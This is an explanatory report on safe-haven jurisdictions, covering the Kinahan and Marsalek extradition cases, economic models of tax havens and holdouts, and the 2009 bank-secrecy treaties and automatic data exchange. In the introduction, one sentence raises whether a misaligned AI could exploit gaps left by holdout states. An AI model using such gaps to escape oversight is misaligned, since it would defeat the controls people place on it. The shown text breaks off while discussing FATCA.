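# Safe-haven jurisdictions: how a few holdouts weaken near-universal international regimes

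## What a safe haven is and why a few can matter

Daniel Kinahan, an Irish boxing promoter, fled to Dubai after gunmen tried to kill him at a weigh-in in Dublin in 2016. Irish prosecutors accuse him of directing a criminal organisation, and in 2022 the United States offered up to $5 million for information that would help convict him. He nonetheless lived and did business in Dubai for about ten years. In April 2026 the Dubai police arrested him on an Irish warrant, and in August the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the federation that includes Dubai, extradited him to Ireland, where a court ordered him to await trial in prison. His father, his brother and two other alleged leaders of the group stayed in Dubai, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) report *Alleged cartel boss Daniel Kinahan charged in Ireland following high security extradition* (2026).

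A safe haven is a jurisdiction where people, assets or activities escape rules that most other states enforce. For Kinahan the rule was criminal law, while for others it is a tax, a duty to report a bank account or a safety standard for ships. Many such rules belong to a coordinated regime, a set of rules that many states agree to apply together. Some regimes now include almost every state. The few states that stay out, or that join but do not apply the rules, are holdouts. Their effect depends largely on how easily the activity can move to them, which varies widely between regimes.

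Most of the evidence comes from five regimes: the exchange of bank account data, the global minimum tax on large companies, blacklists against money laundering, ship registration, and the pursuit of ransomware gangs, which use software that locks or steals data so they can demand payment. This evidence also bears on two newer questions: how holdouts would affect an international agreement on AI, and whether a misaligned AI (one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend) could use the gaps that holdouts leave.

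### Making law and enforcing it

Havens exist because international law treats making rules very differently from enforcing them. A state has wide freedom to make rules about conduct abroad. Nearly every legal system punishes some offences committed abroad, and many treat a crime as domestic if it has effects at home. International law does not stop Ireland from prosecuting a man for directing killings in Dublin from Dubai.

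A state may not arrest, search or seize on another state's territory unless that state consents or a treaty or customary rule allows it. So Irish detectives could not lawfully have flown to Dubai and taken Kinahan home. States guard this principle closely even when they agree to cooperate. For example, United Nations negotiators wrote into a draft convention on cybercrime that its parties must carry out their duties consistently with the sovereign equality of states.

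So the pursuing state needs the host state's help, which two kinds of treaty organise. Under an extradition treaty, one state arrests a person and hands them over to the other for trial or punishment, even if it lacks the power to try the offence itself. Under a mutual legal assistance treaty, one state gathers evidence for the other, for example by questioning witnesses or obtaining bank records. An Interpol Red Notice is weaker than either treaty. Finextra's *Marsalek joins Interpol's most wanted ranks* describes it as a request to police forces worldwide to find and provisionally arrest someone, and each state decides for itself how to respond.

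Ireland and the UAE brought both kinds of treaty into force on 18 May 2025 (Government of Ireland, *Joint Statement on Cooperation on Criminal Justice Matters*, 2025). The Dubai police say they caught Kinahan within 48 hours of a warrant being issued (The Irish Times, *Cartel leader Daniel Kinahan arrested in Dubai following covert police operation*, 2026). He was handed over after a final ruling by the Dubai Court of Cassation (Huda Ata, *No safe haven*, 2026).

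The missing treaty does not explain all ten years, though. According to *Half a victory*, by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, the Irish police sent their file to the public prosecutor in 2023, and the prosecutor approved a charge only in early 2026. Until then Ireland had no charge on which to request Kinahan's extradition. The UAE had also arrested his associate Sean McGovern in late 2024, months before the treaties took effect, so a willing government can act before a treaty is in force. A treaty adds a regular procedure that courts can apply, but that procedure has limits. Kinahan could appeal at two or more levels in the UAE, and Ireland may try him only for the offences in the warrant.

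Jan Marsalek's case shows what happens when the host country does not cooperate. Marsalek was chief operating officer of Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020, and German prosecutors want him for fraud. The Moscow Times' *Fugitive Wirecard Executive Living in Moscow Under False Identity, Investigation Reveals* (2025) reports that a group of news organisations found him living in Moscow under a false name, with close ties to Russia's security service. The Jerusalem Post's *Russian spy claims role in ousting Austrian chancellor Kurz* also describes him as a fugitive. Germany's fraud law covers what he allegedly did, and Interpol has listed him, but German officers still have no power in Moscow.

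### Holdouts, free riders and weak states

A holdout differs from a free rider, who enjoys a benefit without contributing to it, though the two are easy to confuse. In *Free Riders, Holdouts, and Public Use* (2009), the economist Thomas Miceli uses two small games to distinguish them. Some constructed numbers that fit his conditions illustrate the difference.

Suppose a good costs its buyer 10 and gives the buyer and a neighbour a benefit of 7 each. If both buy, each pays 10 and receives 14, a gain of 4. But if only one buys, the buyer loses 3 and the other gains 7 without paying, so each has a reason to free ride and neither buys.

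In one sense, a holdout is someone who refuses a deal to get a better price. Suppose a developer wants two adjoining plots, worth 100 each on their own and 240 together. If both owners sell at once, each gets 120. If one sells while the other waits, the seller gets 100 and the one who waits gets 140. Both therefore wait, and if the delay costs 10 in all, each ends up with 115.

Miceli's remedies are to tax the free rider and to force the landowner to sell. Both require a government with authority over the parties, and no government has that authority over states.

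In international regimes, "holdout" has a wider meaning that covers any state that stays outside or does not apply the rules, whatever its motive. Some holdouts bargain like Miceli's landowners, while others profit from the activity that the regime drives out. The second group differs from free riders. A free rider that stays out of a climate treaty benefits from other countries' emissions cuts without undoing them, except to the extent that industry moves there to avoid the cuts. A haven takes in the activity that members are trying to control. It also depends on members keeping their rules, since nobody would pay to escape a rule that no state enforced.

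A third kind of state would enforce the rules if it could, but lacks the police, courts or records to do so. Outsiders often cannot tell it from an unwilling state, because both may show nominal compliance, passing the required laws without enforcing them. The two need different remedies. Sanctions may change the incentives of a government that profits from being a haven, but they will not supply the police, courts or records that another state lacks.

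### Additive and weakest-link problems

Some shared aims can survive a few holdouts, but others cannot. Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) gave economists the standard way to describe this difference. The usual assumption was that a community's result is the sum of its members' contributions. Hirshleifer added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the result equals the smallest contribution. Under the best-shot rule, it equals the largest, as when one success is enough for everybody.

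Scott Barrett, in *Why cooperate?* (2007), applied the same division to states. He distinguishes "aggregate efforts", which depend on what all states do together, from "weakest links", which depend on the states that contribute the least. The philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2009), in a review also titled *Why Cooperate?*, gives the standard examples. Slowing climate change is an aggregate effort, and Monaco and Montenegro emit so little that it can succeed without them. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link problem because the disease can spread again from any country that still has it. Barrett concludes that failed states can be the weak links in such an effort, which gives every other state a reason to support their development.

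Additive problems are not necessarily easier. Barrett contrasts two of them. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer penalised trade with countries that refused to comply, once enough others had signed. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change bound only 38 wealthy countries and let more than 150 others benefit without having to cut their own emissions. Anomaly accepts the contrast but thinks it is incomplete, because replacing ozone-damaging chemicals was cheap and replacing fossil fuels was not. That seems right, and it is a reason not to credit a treaty's design with everything that followed.

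Hirshleifer also found that communities fall short of the ideal by less under the weakest-link rule than under ordinary summation, because anyone who slackens lowers the whole result, including their own share of it. He used this to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters.

The argument assumes that every member wants the result. This is a fair assumption for polio eradication, because no government gains from the disease. But a haven may gain a good deal from blocking the result, and then its veto works against everyone else.

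### Why counting members misleads

Most regimes that havens trouble lie somewhere between the additive and the weakest-link case. What places them is displacement, the movement of an activity to a haven in response to a rule elsewhere. A simple formula captures the idea. Let *A* be the total amount of some activity, *c* the share of it that takes place in member states, *m* the share of that part which is able to move, and *K* the most that havens can absorb. The amount that escapes is then

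*E* = *A*(1 − *c*) + the smaller of *K* and *A* · *c* · *m*.

The first term is the activity that was outside the regime from the start. The second is the activity that moves to the havens once the rule takes effect, which is all that can move or as much of it as the havens can absorb.

In a hypothetical regime, member states hold 95 of 100 units of activity, and 60 percent of those 95, or 57 units, can move. If the havens have unlimited room, all 57 leave and join the 5 already outside, so 62 escape. If the havens can absorb only 20 more, 25 escape. If nothing can move, only the original 5 escape. Coverage is 95 percent in all three cases, but the regime's reach, the share of activity it actually controls, is 38 percent in the first, 75 percent in the second and 95 percent in the third.

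The table adds what happens when most of the remaining holdouts join and coverage rises to 99 percent, with the havens' capacity unchanged.

| Constructed case | Units that escape at 95% coverage | Units that escape at 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing can move | 5 | 1 |
| 60% can move, havens absorb at most 20 | 25 | 21 |
| 60% can move, havens absorb any amount | 62 | 60.4 |

If nothing can move, the problem is purely additive, so bringing 4 more units under the rule means 4 fewer escape. The same is true if the havens are already full. If the havens have unlimited capacity, 2.4 of those 4 units move to the remaining havens, and the number escaping falls by only 1.6. If everything could move (*m* = 1), all 100 units would escape however many states had joined, as long as one haven had enough room. In this weakest-link case, nearly the whole gain comes from closing the last haven, which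 then has all the displaced business and the most to lose.

Which holdouts join can matter more than how many, because some provide more capacity than others. If the states that joined in the middle row had been providing half of the havens' capacity, *K* would fall from 20 to 10, and 11 units would escape instead of 21.

The formula is crude. It holds the total amount of activity fixed, although a rule also leads some people to comply or give up the activity. It counts everything outside the regime as escaping, although a non-member may have good laws of its own. It also assumes that every member complies in practice. If states with 10 of the 95 units comply only nominally, true coverage is 85 percent and 15 units escape even when no activity can move, which a list of signatories would not show.

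### What makes a haven useful

The formula already includes two of the conditions for a useful haven. The activity must be able to move there, and the haven must have the capacity to take it.

Moving an asset to a haven is often easier than it looks, because the owner can move only the legal title and leave the asset where it is. Brian Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, describes a typical arrangement in which a trust in Liechtenstein owns a company in Jersey, which controls companies in the Cayman Islands. Those companies own a flat in Miami and a yacht that is kept in Sardinia but titled in Panama. The oligarch who benefits need not live in any of these places. A haven also need not be a small island or an outsider. Nussbaum points to Delaware, South Dakota and Wyoming, which compete within the United States for companies, trusts and wealthy residents.

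Capacity depends on what is moving. A registry can add another company at almost no cost, so *K* is close to unlimited for registrations of that kind. People, factories and machines need housing, power and skilled labour, which few places can offer at short notice. Fugitives may also have fewer choices than one would think. Noel Browne, a retired Irish detective who worked on the Kinahan case, told the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime that the group's leaders had stayed in Dubai even after McGovern's extradition, which suggested to him that their options were narrowing. They may also have stayed because they had homes and companies there, or because they expected to win in court.

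The user of a haven must also stay connected to the outside world. Money that nobody can spend abroad is worth little to its owner. Kinahan made millions from boxing while he lived in Dubai, and his company represented fighters who competed elsewhere. This need for outside connections gives other states their main opportunity to intervene, since they can do so without the haven's consent. A chokepoint is something that users of a haven still need and cooperating states control, such as dollar payments, ports or advanced chips. The United States imposed sanctions on Kinahan while he was still out of reach of its police, and ICIJ reported that his wife later sold some of her Dubai properties.

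Finally, the haven has to protect its users by refusing requests, answering them slowly or keeping no records that anyone could ask for. This protection can conflict with connection to the rest of the world. Russia appears to give Marsalek nearly complete protection, but he lives under another man's name and is unlikely to run a public company again. Dubai let Kinahan trade with the world for a decade, but a government that depends on such trade has more reason to listen when other governments ask for someone back.

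## Why the last havens are the hardest to close

Governments that shelter outsiders often do it for money. They write company, tax or secrecy laws that appeal to foreigners, then earn fees and taxes from the business this attracts. Ronen Palan, a scholar of international relations, calls this the commercialisation of state sovereignty, because these governments are selling their right to make their own law. In *Tax havens and the commercialisation of state sovereignty* (2002), Palan reports that recent counts had found about seventy tax havens, most of them booking centres for London, Tokyo and New York. Such a haven supplies an address and a set of rules for work done elsewhere.

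Palan argues in *History of tax havens* that havens grew out of the conflict between national legal systems and a rapidly integrating world market, rather than out of tax rises after the Second World War. The dates support this, since his history starts in the 1880s in New Jersey, when the state badly needed money. A New York lawyer named Dill persuaded the governor to raise it by taxing every company with its headquarters there, and New Jersey's liberal company law attracted the companies. Delaware set out to copy this success in 1898, and the poor Swiss canton of Zug followed in the 1920s. British judges added another technique in 1929, when they ruled that a company registered in London but active only abroad owed no British tax. In 1934 Switzerland made it a crime to breach bank secrecy.

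Laws of this kind are easy to copy. From 1966 one Pacific island after another copied them, and Palan quotes the political scientist Jason Sharman as saying that their fierce competition often produced "only the thinnest of margins". When there are many sellers, the business may be worth little to each of them, but it becomes worth more to those that remain when others leave.

### Why small states gain most

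*Tax Competition with Parasitic Tax Havens* (Slemrod and Wilson, 2006) models havens as sellers of "concealment services" to companies that want to hide taxable income. To become a haven, a country must give up its tax on capital and rely on a worse mix of taxes. That costs each resident about the same in any country, so the total cost grows with population. The income from selling concealment doesn't grow with population, because a company needs a separate jurisdiction but gains nothing from a larger one.

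Suppose the business brings in $50 million a year, and the worse tax system costs each resident $500. A country of 50,000 people pays $25 million and comes out $25 million ahead. A country of 100,000 breaks even, and one of 5 million loses almost $2.5 billion.

The havens that governments have complained about fit this pattern. In 2000 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a list of 35 uncooperative tax havens. Slemrod and Wilson calculated that their average population was 284,000. The listed havens made up more than 15 percent of the world's countries but held 0.15 percent of its people, and 27 of them were islands.

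The profits passing through a haven can far exceed its national income. Wilson (2014), in *Tax Havens in a World of Competing Countries*, reproduces figures showing that the profits of American-controlled companies equaled 646 percent of national income in Bermuda and 547 percent in the Cayman Islands, but 18 percent in Luxembourg and 3.5 percent in Switzerland. A 1 percent tax on those profits would raise revenue equal to about 6.5 percent of national income in Bermuda and less than 0.04 percent in Switzerland.

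Small countries are more likely to be tax havens if they are also well governed. In *Which countries become tax havens?*, Dharmapala and Hines (2009) compared 33 havens with 176 other countries and territories on a governance index that covers areas such as the rule of law and control of corruption. They estimated that a typical country with under a million people has a 26 percent chance of being a haven if its governance is like Brazil's, and a 61 percent chance if it is like Portugal's. They found almost no badly governed havens.

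Dharmapala and Hines argue that low taxes attract little business to a place where investors do not trust the courts or officials. American firms' investment did respond much more to tax differences among well-governed countries than among badly governed ones. A haven's income may also pay for better government, although Dharmapala and Hines found the same link between good governance and being a haven when they used older measures of governance.

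Only a limited number of countries can succeed as tax havens, and those that do have prospered. Dharmapala and Hines cite an estimate that haven economies grew 3.3 percent a year per capita between 1982 and 1999, compared with a world average of 1.4 percent. A government that has seen such growth will want a lot in exchange for giving up the business.

### What it costs to buy out two havens

How much it will want depends on how many competitors it has. Elsayyad and Konrad (2010), in *Fighting Multiple Tax Havens*, worked this out in a model that the *Journal of International Economics* published in 2012. The model has three players: two havens and one high-tax country, which stands for the OECD and whose residents own all the capital. They move in this order:

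1. The high-tax country offers the havens money to close, which in practice means handing over full information about their foreign clients. Each haven accepts or refuses.
2. The high-tax country sets its tax rate, up to some political ceiling.
3. Any haven that is still open sets its fee.
4. The owners of capital put it where they pay least, within limits.

Some capital always stays in its home country. Some will go to only one particular haven, perhaps because the owner speaks the language or lives nearby. The rest goes to whichever haven charges the lowest fee.

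In a hypothetical example, a country has 100 units of capital and a tax of 1 on each unit. Of these units, 80 always stay at home, 8 go only to the larger haven, 4 go only to the smaller one, and 8 can go to either. The government needs revenue so badly that it keeps its tax at the ceiling even though it loses the 20 mobile units.

When both havens are open, each has a reason to undercut the other to win the footloose capital. But discounts also reduce what a haven earns from its loyal clients, so once fees fall far enough, it earns more by giving up the footloose capital and charging loyal clients the full 1. No pair of fees is stable, so the havens vary their fees unpredictably. On average the larger haven earns 8 and the smaller one 6. The owners of the 20 mobile units therefore pay 14 in fees, 6 less than they would pay in tax.

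If the larger haven closes, its 8 loyal units go home. The smaller one keeps its own 4 units, gains all 8 footloose units, and can charge every client a fee equal to the tax, so its income doubles from 6 to 12. If the smaller haven closes instead, the larger one's income doubles from 8 to 16.

This is why the high-tax country never gains by closing only one haven. To close the larger one, it must pay that haven the 8 the haven was earning, which cancels out the 8 it collects in tax on the capital that comes home. Its residents also lose their discount of 6, because they now pay the surviving haven the full rate on whatever capital is still abroad. Closing only the smaller haven is worse, because it costs 6 and brings back only 4 in tax.

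Buying out both havens in turn does not solve the problem. The larger haven accepts 8 because it knows the buyer would never close only the smaller one, so refusing would leave both open. The smaller haven is then the only one left and wants 12. The payments total 20, which is all the tax the high-tax country recovers, and its residents have still lost their 6. Starting with the smaller haven would cost even more, 6 and then 16. Elsayyad and Konrad therefore advise approaching the most successful haven first if a sequence is unavoidable. They observed that recent agreements to exchange tax information had mostly concentrated on smaller havens instead.

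A joint offer works better. The high-tax country promises to pay 8 to one haven and 6 to the other, but only if both accept. Neither can hope to be the last haven left, so each compares the offer with what it earns under competition. Both close for a total of 14, and the country recovers 20 in tax. The remaining 6 equals what its residents lose, so the country gains only if a unit of public revenue is worth more than a unit in private hands. Elsayyad and Konrad assume that it is, because other taxes are costly to raise.

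The difference between joint and sequential offers is largest when no capital is loyal to either haven. The two havens then compete their fees down to zero, so in theory both would accept a joint offer to close without payment. If they were approached one at a time, the second would still want the full value of the footloose capital.

The cheap deal depends on a believable threat to walk away if one haven refuses. It can also fail if the havens mistrust each other, because a haven that expects the other to refuse loses nothing by refusing too. Elsayyad and Konrad suggest a small payment to any haven that accepts when the other refuses. They model payments mainly for simplicity, although real campaigns have relied more on threats.

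### The same problem with four havens

A simpler model extends the point to more havens. Suppose *n* identical havens share a market and have no costs or loyal clients. Each decides how much of the service to sell, given what the others sell. The fee is *p* = 1 − *Q*, where *Q* is the total sold. Each haven then sells 1/(*n* + 1) at a fee of 1/(*n* + 1), so it earns 1/(*n* + 1)². The table shows these profits multiplied by 1,000.

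| Havens still open | Fee | Total business | Profit of each haven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 40 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 62.5 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 111 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 250 |

Buying out the havens one at a time costs 40 + 62.5 + 111 + 250, or about 464, and more than half of that goes to the last one. A deal that takes effect only if all four accept costs 4 × 40 = 160. The figure of 464 is also probably too low, because each haven may ask for more than its current profit. A haven that expects the campaign to continue has a reason to wait, like the landowner in Miceli's example who wants to sell last.

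Closing three of the four havens cuts the total business only from 0.80 to 0.50, which leaves more than three-fifths of it in place.

Penalties have the same problem. If every open haven faces a penalty of 50, one will leave and the other three will stay, because they now earn 62.5 each, more than the penalty. A penalty of 100 leaves two havens open, and a penalty of 200 leaves one. Only a penalty above 250 closes them all, even though it falls on every haven at once. Acting on all the havens at the same time is therefore not enough, and the joint offer is cheap because it is conditional on every haven accepting.

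This example and Elsayyad and Konrad's model leave out new entrants. In Slemrod and Wilson's model, rising fees draw larger countries into the business, which would limit the last haven's profit but also undo some of the closures. Dharmapala and Hines compared lists of havens from 1994 and 2002 and found no significant additions, which suggests that entry was slow in those years. But most existing havens were still open then, so the incentive to enter was weaker than it might become if many closed.

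Slemrod and Wilson also disagree with Elsayyad and Konrad about partial success. They find that closing a few of the largest havens can leave every country better off, including the remaining havens. The two models differ in how clients respond to price. In Slemrod and Wilson's, companies buy less concealment when it costs more, so governments can spend less on enforcement and collect more tax. In Elsayyad and Konrad's, mobile capital stays abroad at any fee up to the tax rate, so a higher fee only moves money from its owners to the haven. Real clients probably fall somewhere between, so the gain from closing only some havens depends on how many clients stop using havens when fees rise.

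Both papers favour starting with the largest havens, but they define "largest" differently. For Slemrod and Wilson, it means the most populous haven, which gains so little from the business that it has little objection to giving it up. For Elsayyad and Konrad, it means the haven with the most loyal clients, which would be the most expensive to leave until last.

### Why profitable havens sometimes give in

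Some havens give up secrecy without being paid to, even though it is profitable. Konrad and Stolper (2016), in *Coordination and the fight against tax havens*, explain this by looking at the clients. Someone who hides money abroad needs the haven to keep its secrets for years. If the haven's government later hands over its records, the client may owe the tax and a fine, and it may be too late to move the money to another haven.

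In the model, investors move first, each deciding whether to pay tax at home or hide capital in the haven. The haven then sees how much capital has arrived and decides whether to keep its secrecy. Secrecy brings in fees but also international pressure, which costs the haven a fixed amount however many clients it has.

Expectations can then be self-fulfilling. If investors expect the haven to hold out, they bring their money, and the fees cover the cost of the pressure. If they expect it to give in, they stay away, and it gives in because it has too little business to defend. The same haven under the same pressure can therefore hold out or give in depending on what investors expect, much as a sound bank can fail if enough depositors expect it to.

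To find out which outcome to expect, Konrad and Stolper add a little uncertainty. Each investor has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of what the pressure costs the haven. An investor who is exactly undecided cannot tell whether the others are more optimistic or less, and so treats every level of turnout as equally likely. That is enough to produce a single threshold. Leaving aside costs that grow with the number of clients, the most pressure that the haven can resist is

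*P* = *f* × (*t* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*),

where *f* is the haven's fee, *t* is the tax at home and *d* is what an investor pays if the haven gives in. The first part, *f*, is what the haven earns if everyone comes. The fraction measures how willing investors are to take the risk. It compares what they save if the haven holds firm with the whole difference between the good outcome and the bad one.

Havens can resist the most pressure when they charge middling fees. If the fee is too low, the haven earns too little to be worth defending, and if it is too high, clients save too little to risk exposure. Suppose the tax is 40 on every 100 of capital and the fine is 20, so that an exposed investor pays 60. With a fee of 5, the haven can resist pressure that costs it up to 3.2. That limit rises to 10.7 with a fee of 25 but falls to 7 with a fee of 35. The best fee in this example is just above 25.

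At that fee, a haven would earn about 25 if every investor used it, yet it gives in once the pressure costs more than 10.7. Between those two figures, it could afford to resist if its clients stayed, but they leave because they do not trust it to resist. Konrad and Stolper think something like this happened in Switzerland, where foreign investors often moved their money out just before new agreements took effect.

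The formula also has awkward implications for high-tax countries. Doubling the fine to 40 cuts the maximum pressure the haven can resist from 10.7 to 6.8. Raising the tax to 50 while the fine stays at 20 increases this maximum to 13.9, because investors have more to gain from hiding money. Konrad and Stolper conclude that high tax rates strengthen havens. Programmes that reduce fines for people who own up also strengthen havens, although governments like these programmes because they bring in revenue.

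These results complicate the idea that the last haven is the strongest. In *Buckling under pressure*, Konrad and Stolper (2016) accept that closures enrich the surviving havens, which they call the "last haven standing effect". But in Elsayyad and Konrad's model, a lone haven raises its fee to the tax rate, and *P* then falls to zero because the fee would consume everything clients saved by taking the risk. A government that understood this would charge less and keep its clients' trust. It would still be richer than when it had rivals, though not by as much as the four-haven example suggests. Neither paper settles how far a last haven would raise its fee, since Konrad and Stolper treat the fee as given.

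Pressure on one haven can also make another safer. *Coordination Effects among Global Games* (Margalef España, 2021) extends the model to two havens that investors must choose between. Threatening the haven that investors trust more reduces evasion, but threatening the less trusted one too harshly increases evasion, because investors crowd into the other haven and their numbers help it survive. Equal threats against both always reduce evasion. This is theory from a doctoral project, but it gives a separate reason to start with the strongest havens or to treat them all alike.

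### The case for leaving some havens open

Some economists doubt that closing tax havens is a good idea. Dharmapala and Hines cite work by Desai, Foley and Hines (2006), which suggests that a nearby haven stimulates business activity in high-tax countries. This may be because a company accepts a high tax rate more readily if it can shelter part of its profit.

Qing Hong and Michael Smart formalised this argument, which Wilson summarises. If a government taxes all companies at 30 percent, a multinational can leave but a local bakery cannot. If the multinational uses a haven to bring its rate down to 15 percent, it may stay and invest, while the government still collects 30 percent from the bakery. In Hong and Smart's model, the government may even raise its tax rate, because mobile firms no longer leave. Niels Johannesen adds that havens can undercut countries with moderately low taxes, which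 may then give up competing and raise their rates.

Slemrod and Wilson argue that governments would do better to offer mobile companies a lower rate openly, because havens use up the time of lawyers, accountants and tax inspectors. They add that governments spend a good deal on fighting havens, which would be strange if governments found havens useful. Hong and Smart answer that a government cannot easily tell which companies are mobile, whereas with havens those companies select themselves.

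That is a fair point, but Wilson still finds no fully convincing explanation of why governments should need havens for this purpose. He also cites a model he built with Steeve Mongrain, in which countries can offer foreign firms a special tax rate. Under one set of assumptions, competition for those firms leaves the countries with only five-ninths of the revenue they would collect with a single rate for everyone. Other assumptions reverse the result. But Slemrod and Wilson concede that if a country has to tax wages and capital at the same rate, they cannot say whether closing every haven would help.

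So the question remains open for legal tax avoidance by companies. The defence depends on the benefit of taxing mobile investment lightly, and letting people hide bank accounts, sail unsafe ships or escape trial brings no similar benefit. Wilson notes that the same secrecy also hides illegal fishing and money that officials have stolen from their own governments.

### Four reasons for holding out

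All these models concern governments that want money. Such a government will compare what it earns as a haven with what it would get by giving up that role, and a large enough offer or penalty should persuade it to stop. The models are less useful for holdouts with other motives.

Some governments are unable to apply the rules. Elsayyad and Konrad assume that a haven which agrees to close can do so, but a weak state may accept the payment and comply only in name. Dharmapala and Hines' findings suggest that such states seldom attract much corporate investment, so weak enforcement may matter less for tax than for other regimes. Criminal gangs have different needs from multinationals and may prefer places where policing is weak.

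Other havens are hostile to the states behind the regime. Konrad and Stolper allow for this by letting the fixed cost of resisting pressure be negative, for example because leaders are proud of defying foreign demands. A haven of that kind stays open even if it has no clients. But the model doesn't explain the hostility. It also leaves out governments that value the damage itself, as Russia may when ransomware gangs on its territory attack its rivals. The price of buying out such a government depends little on how many other havens are open.

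The remaining reason is that a powerful state can press others to follow a rule while exempting itself, as the United States has done with the exchange of bank data. Elsayyad and Konrad's model doesn't cover this case, because it treats the high-tax countries as one player with no haven business of its own. They say they left aside the problem of coordination among those countries.

Slemrod and Wilson's argument about size does not rule out large havens of this sort, because it assumes that a haven gives up its tax on all capital, including its own residents'. A state that offers special terms only to foreigners, a practice known as ring-fencing, keeps its domestic tax base, so the cost of being a haven no longer grows with its population. Such a state would also be hard to punish, because it may control the payment systems or markets that other governments would need to use against it.

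## Bank secrecy and the exchange of account data

Governments have tried to end bank secrecy twice since 2009. They first pressed each haven to sign treaties with at least a dozen countries, and most of the money that moved in response went to havens without a treaty. Later, more than 100 countries agreed to send each other account data every year, and a good deal of hidden wealth came into the open. These two attempts come closest to testing the haven competition models, though they differed in more than the number of havens they covered.

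### One account under three systems

Suppose a French resident wants to hide €1 million from the tax office. She pays an agent to set up a company in Panama, which takes a few minutes, and the company opens an account at a Swiss bank. The company has no staff, does no business, and exists only so that the account is in its name instead of hers. The bank then invests the money wherever she likes, perhaps in American shares.

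A French resident can legally own an account abroad, but she breaks the law if she doesn't declare the interest, dividends and gains, because France taxes its residents on their worldwide income. She could not easily hide this income in a French bank, because French banks report their customers' investment income to the tax office.

The Swiss bank should know who she is. Rules against money laundering require it to identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns the account, however many companies stand in between. But if Switzerland and France exchange no account data, the tax office in Paris never gets her name from the bank and knows only what she chooses to declare.

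Suppose a French resident holds a Swiss bank account through a Panamanian company. Under exchange on request, France can ask Switzerland about her only by name and only with a documented suspicion that she is evading tax. It may not ask for a list of all its residents with Swiss accounts. If France can meet those conditions, the company does not protect her, because the Swiss bank has to name the person behind it. But a tax office seldom has grounds to suspect someone whose account it does not know about. Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, point out that the United States made only 894 requests between 2006 and 2010 under more than 80 treaties. A single Swiss bank admitted in 2008 to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

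Tax offices still use requests to follow up particular cases. The OECD's *New Global Forum report highlights global progress on transparency* counts more than 18,000 requests to 39 jurisdictions in 2023 and 2024, and 84 percent of them got an answer within six months.

Under automatic exchange, the Swiss bank reports the account to the Swiss tax office each year, whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing. The tax office then sends France the owner's name, the balance, the income and the proceeds of any sales. Because a shell company holds the account, the bank must first decide whether the company is "active" or "passive". A company is active if less than half of its income comes from sources such as interest, dividends and rent, and less than half of its assets are held to produce such income. If the company is passive, the report goes to both Panama and France. If it is active, the report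 goes only to Panama. The French depositor's company is plainly passive, but she first declares its status herself, and the bank only checks her declaration.

### The treaties of 2009

Until 2008 most havens refused to exchange account data even on request. In April 2009, during the financial crisis, the G20 group of large economies threatened sanctions against any haven that did not sign at least 12 information treaties. The OECD listed 42 havens that fell short. Within five days all of them had promised to sign, and the G20 declared the era of bank secrecy over. Havens signed more than 300 treaties by the end of the year. Almost a third of that year's treaties were with other havens, which helped a haven reach 12 without exposing many clients.

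France and Switzerland amended their treaty that August. Over the following months, someone taped one of France's richest people and her wealth manager discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts worth $160 million. The manager thought it was too risky to leave the money in Switzerland or bring it home, so he suggested moving it to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France. The money went back to France only after the tapes became public.

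Johannesen and Zucman set out to measure how common this reaction was. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which compiles statistics on cross-border banking, gave them confidential quarterly figures on deposits in 13 havens from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. The figures were broken down by depositors' country of residence, such as how much French residents had in Switzerland. Johannesen and Zucman compared pairs of countries that signed a treaty with pairs that did not, before and after the signature, allowing for fixed differences between pairs and for worldwide trends such as the crisis.

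A treaty with a haven cut the deposits that a country's residents held there by about 11 percent. Some of those deposits belong to companies with no reason to react. If tax evaders own about half, as Johannesen and Zucman assume, their deposits fell by about 22 percent. So most of the hidden money stayed where it was, perhaps because its owners thought their tax office would never know enough to ask about them.

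Most of the money that left havens after they signed treaties seems to have gone to other havens. Total deposits in havens stayed at about $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the OECD's standard and lost 15 percent of its deposits, while Cyprus signed two and gained 60 percent. Each extra treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by 1.2 percent in havens that still had no treaty with it, but did not raise them in havens that had one.

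These estimates allow a rough calculation of how much of the money leaving the signing haven went to other havens. If French residents hold 100 units in havens, 10 of them in the haven that signs, an 11 percent fall there moves 1.1 units out. The estimates imply that such a treaty raises French deposits in the other havens by 1.2 percent on average, which on 90 units is also about 1.1. The margins of error are wide, so the close match is partly luck, but nothing in the figures suggests that much money returned to France.

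Two checks count against the possibility that the havens that signed were already losing business. Deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, did not fall after a treaty, and deposits in the country-haven pairs that signed had not been growing more slowly in the year before. The evidence that money moved to other havens is weaker than the evidence that it left. Johannesen and Zucman can no longer detect the shift when they allow for yearly shocks to each country and each haven at once.

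The French depositor's account would have appeared in the BIS figures as Panamanian. On paper, residents of other havens owned almost a quarter of all deposits in havens, about $550 billion, and shell companies probably held most of it. These deposits also fell when the haven where the bank was located signed treaties with non-haven countries. If a country's residents openly held a tenth of a haven's deposits from non-haven countries, a treaty with that country reduced the haven's deposits from other havens by about 6 percent. If those residents also owned a tenth of the money in shell companies, they moved more than half of their share out of the haven.

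The rule requiring havens to sign 12 treaties gave them a reason to stop at 12. A complete network would have needed about 11,000 treaties, but havens signed only 861 new or amended ones between 2004 and mid-2011. Johannesen and Zucman concluded that governments should seek a single agreement with all havens at once, which Elsayyad and Konrad also recommended based on their model.

### From FATCA to a common standard

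The United States had already chosen another method with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010, which requires foreign banks to report their American account holders to the US tax authority. If a bank refuses, the United States withholds tax from payments the bank receives from America.

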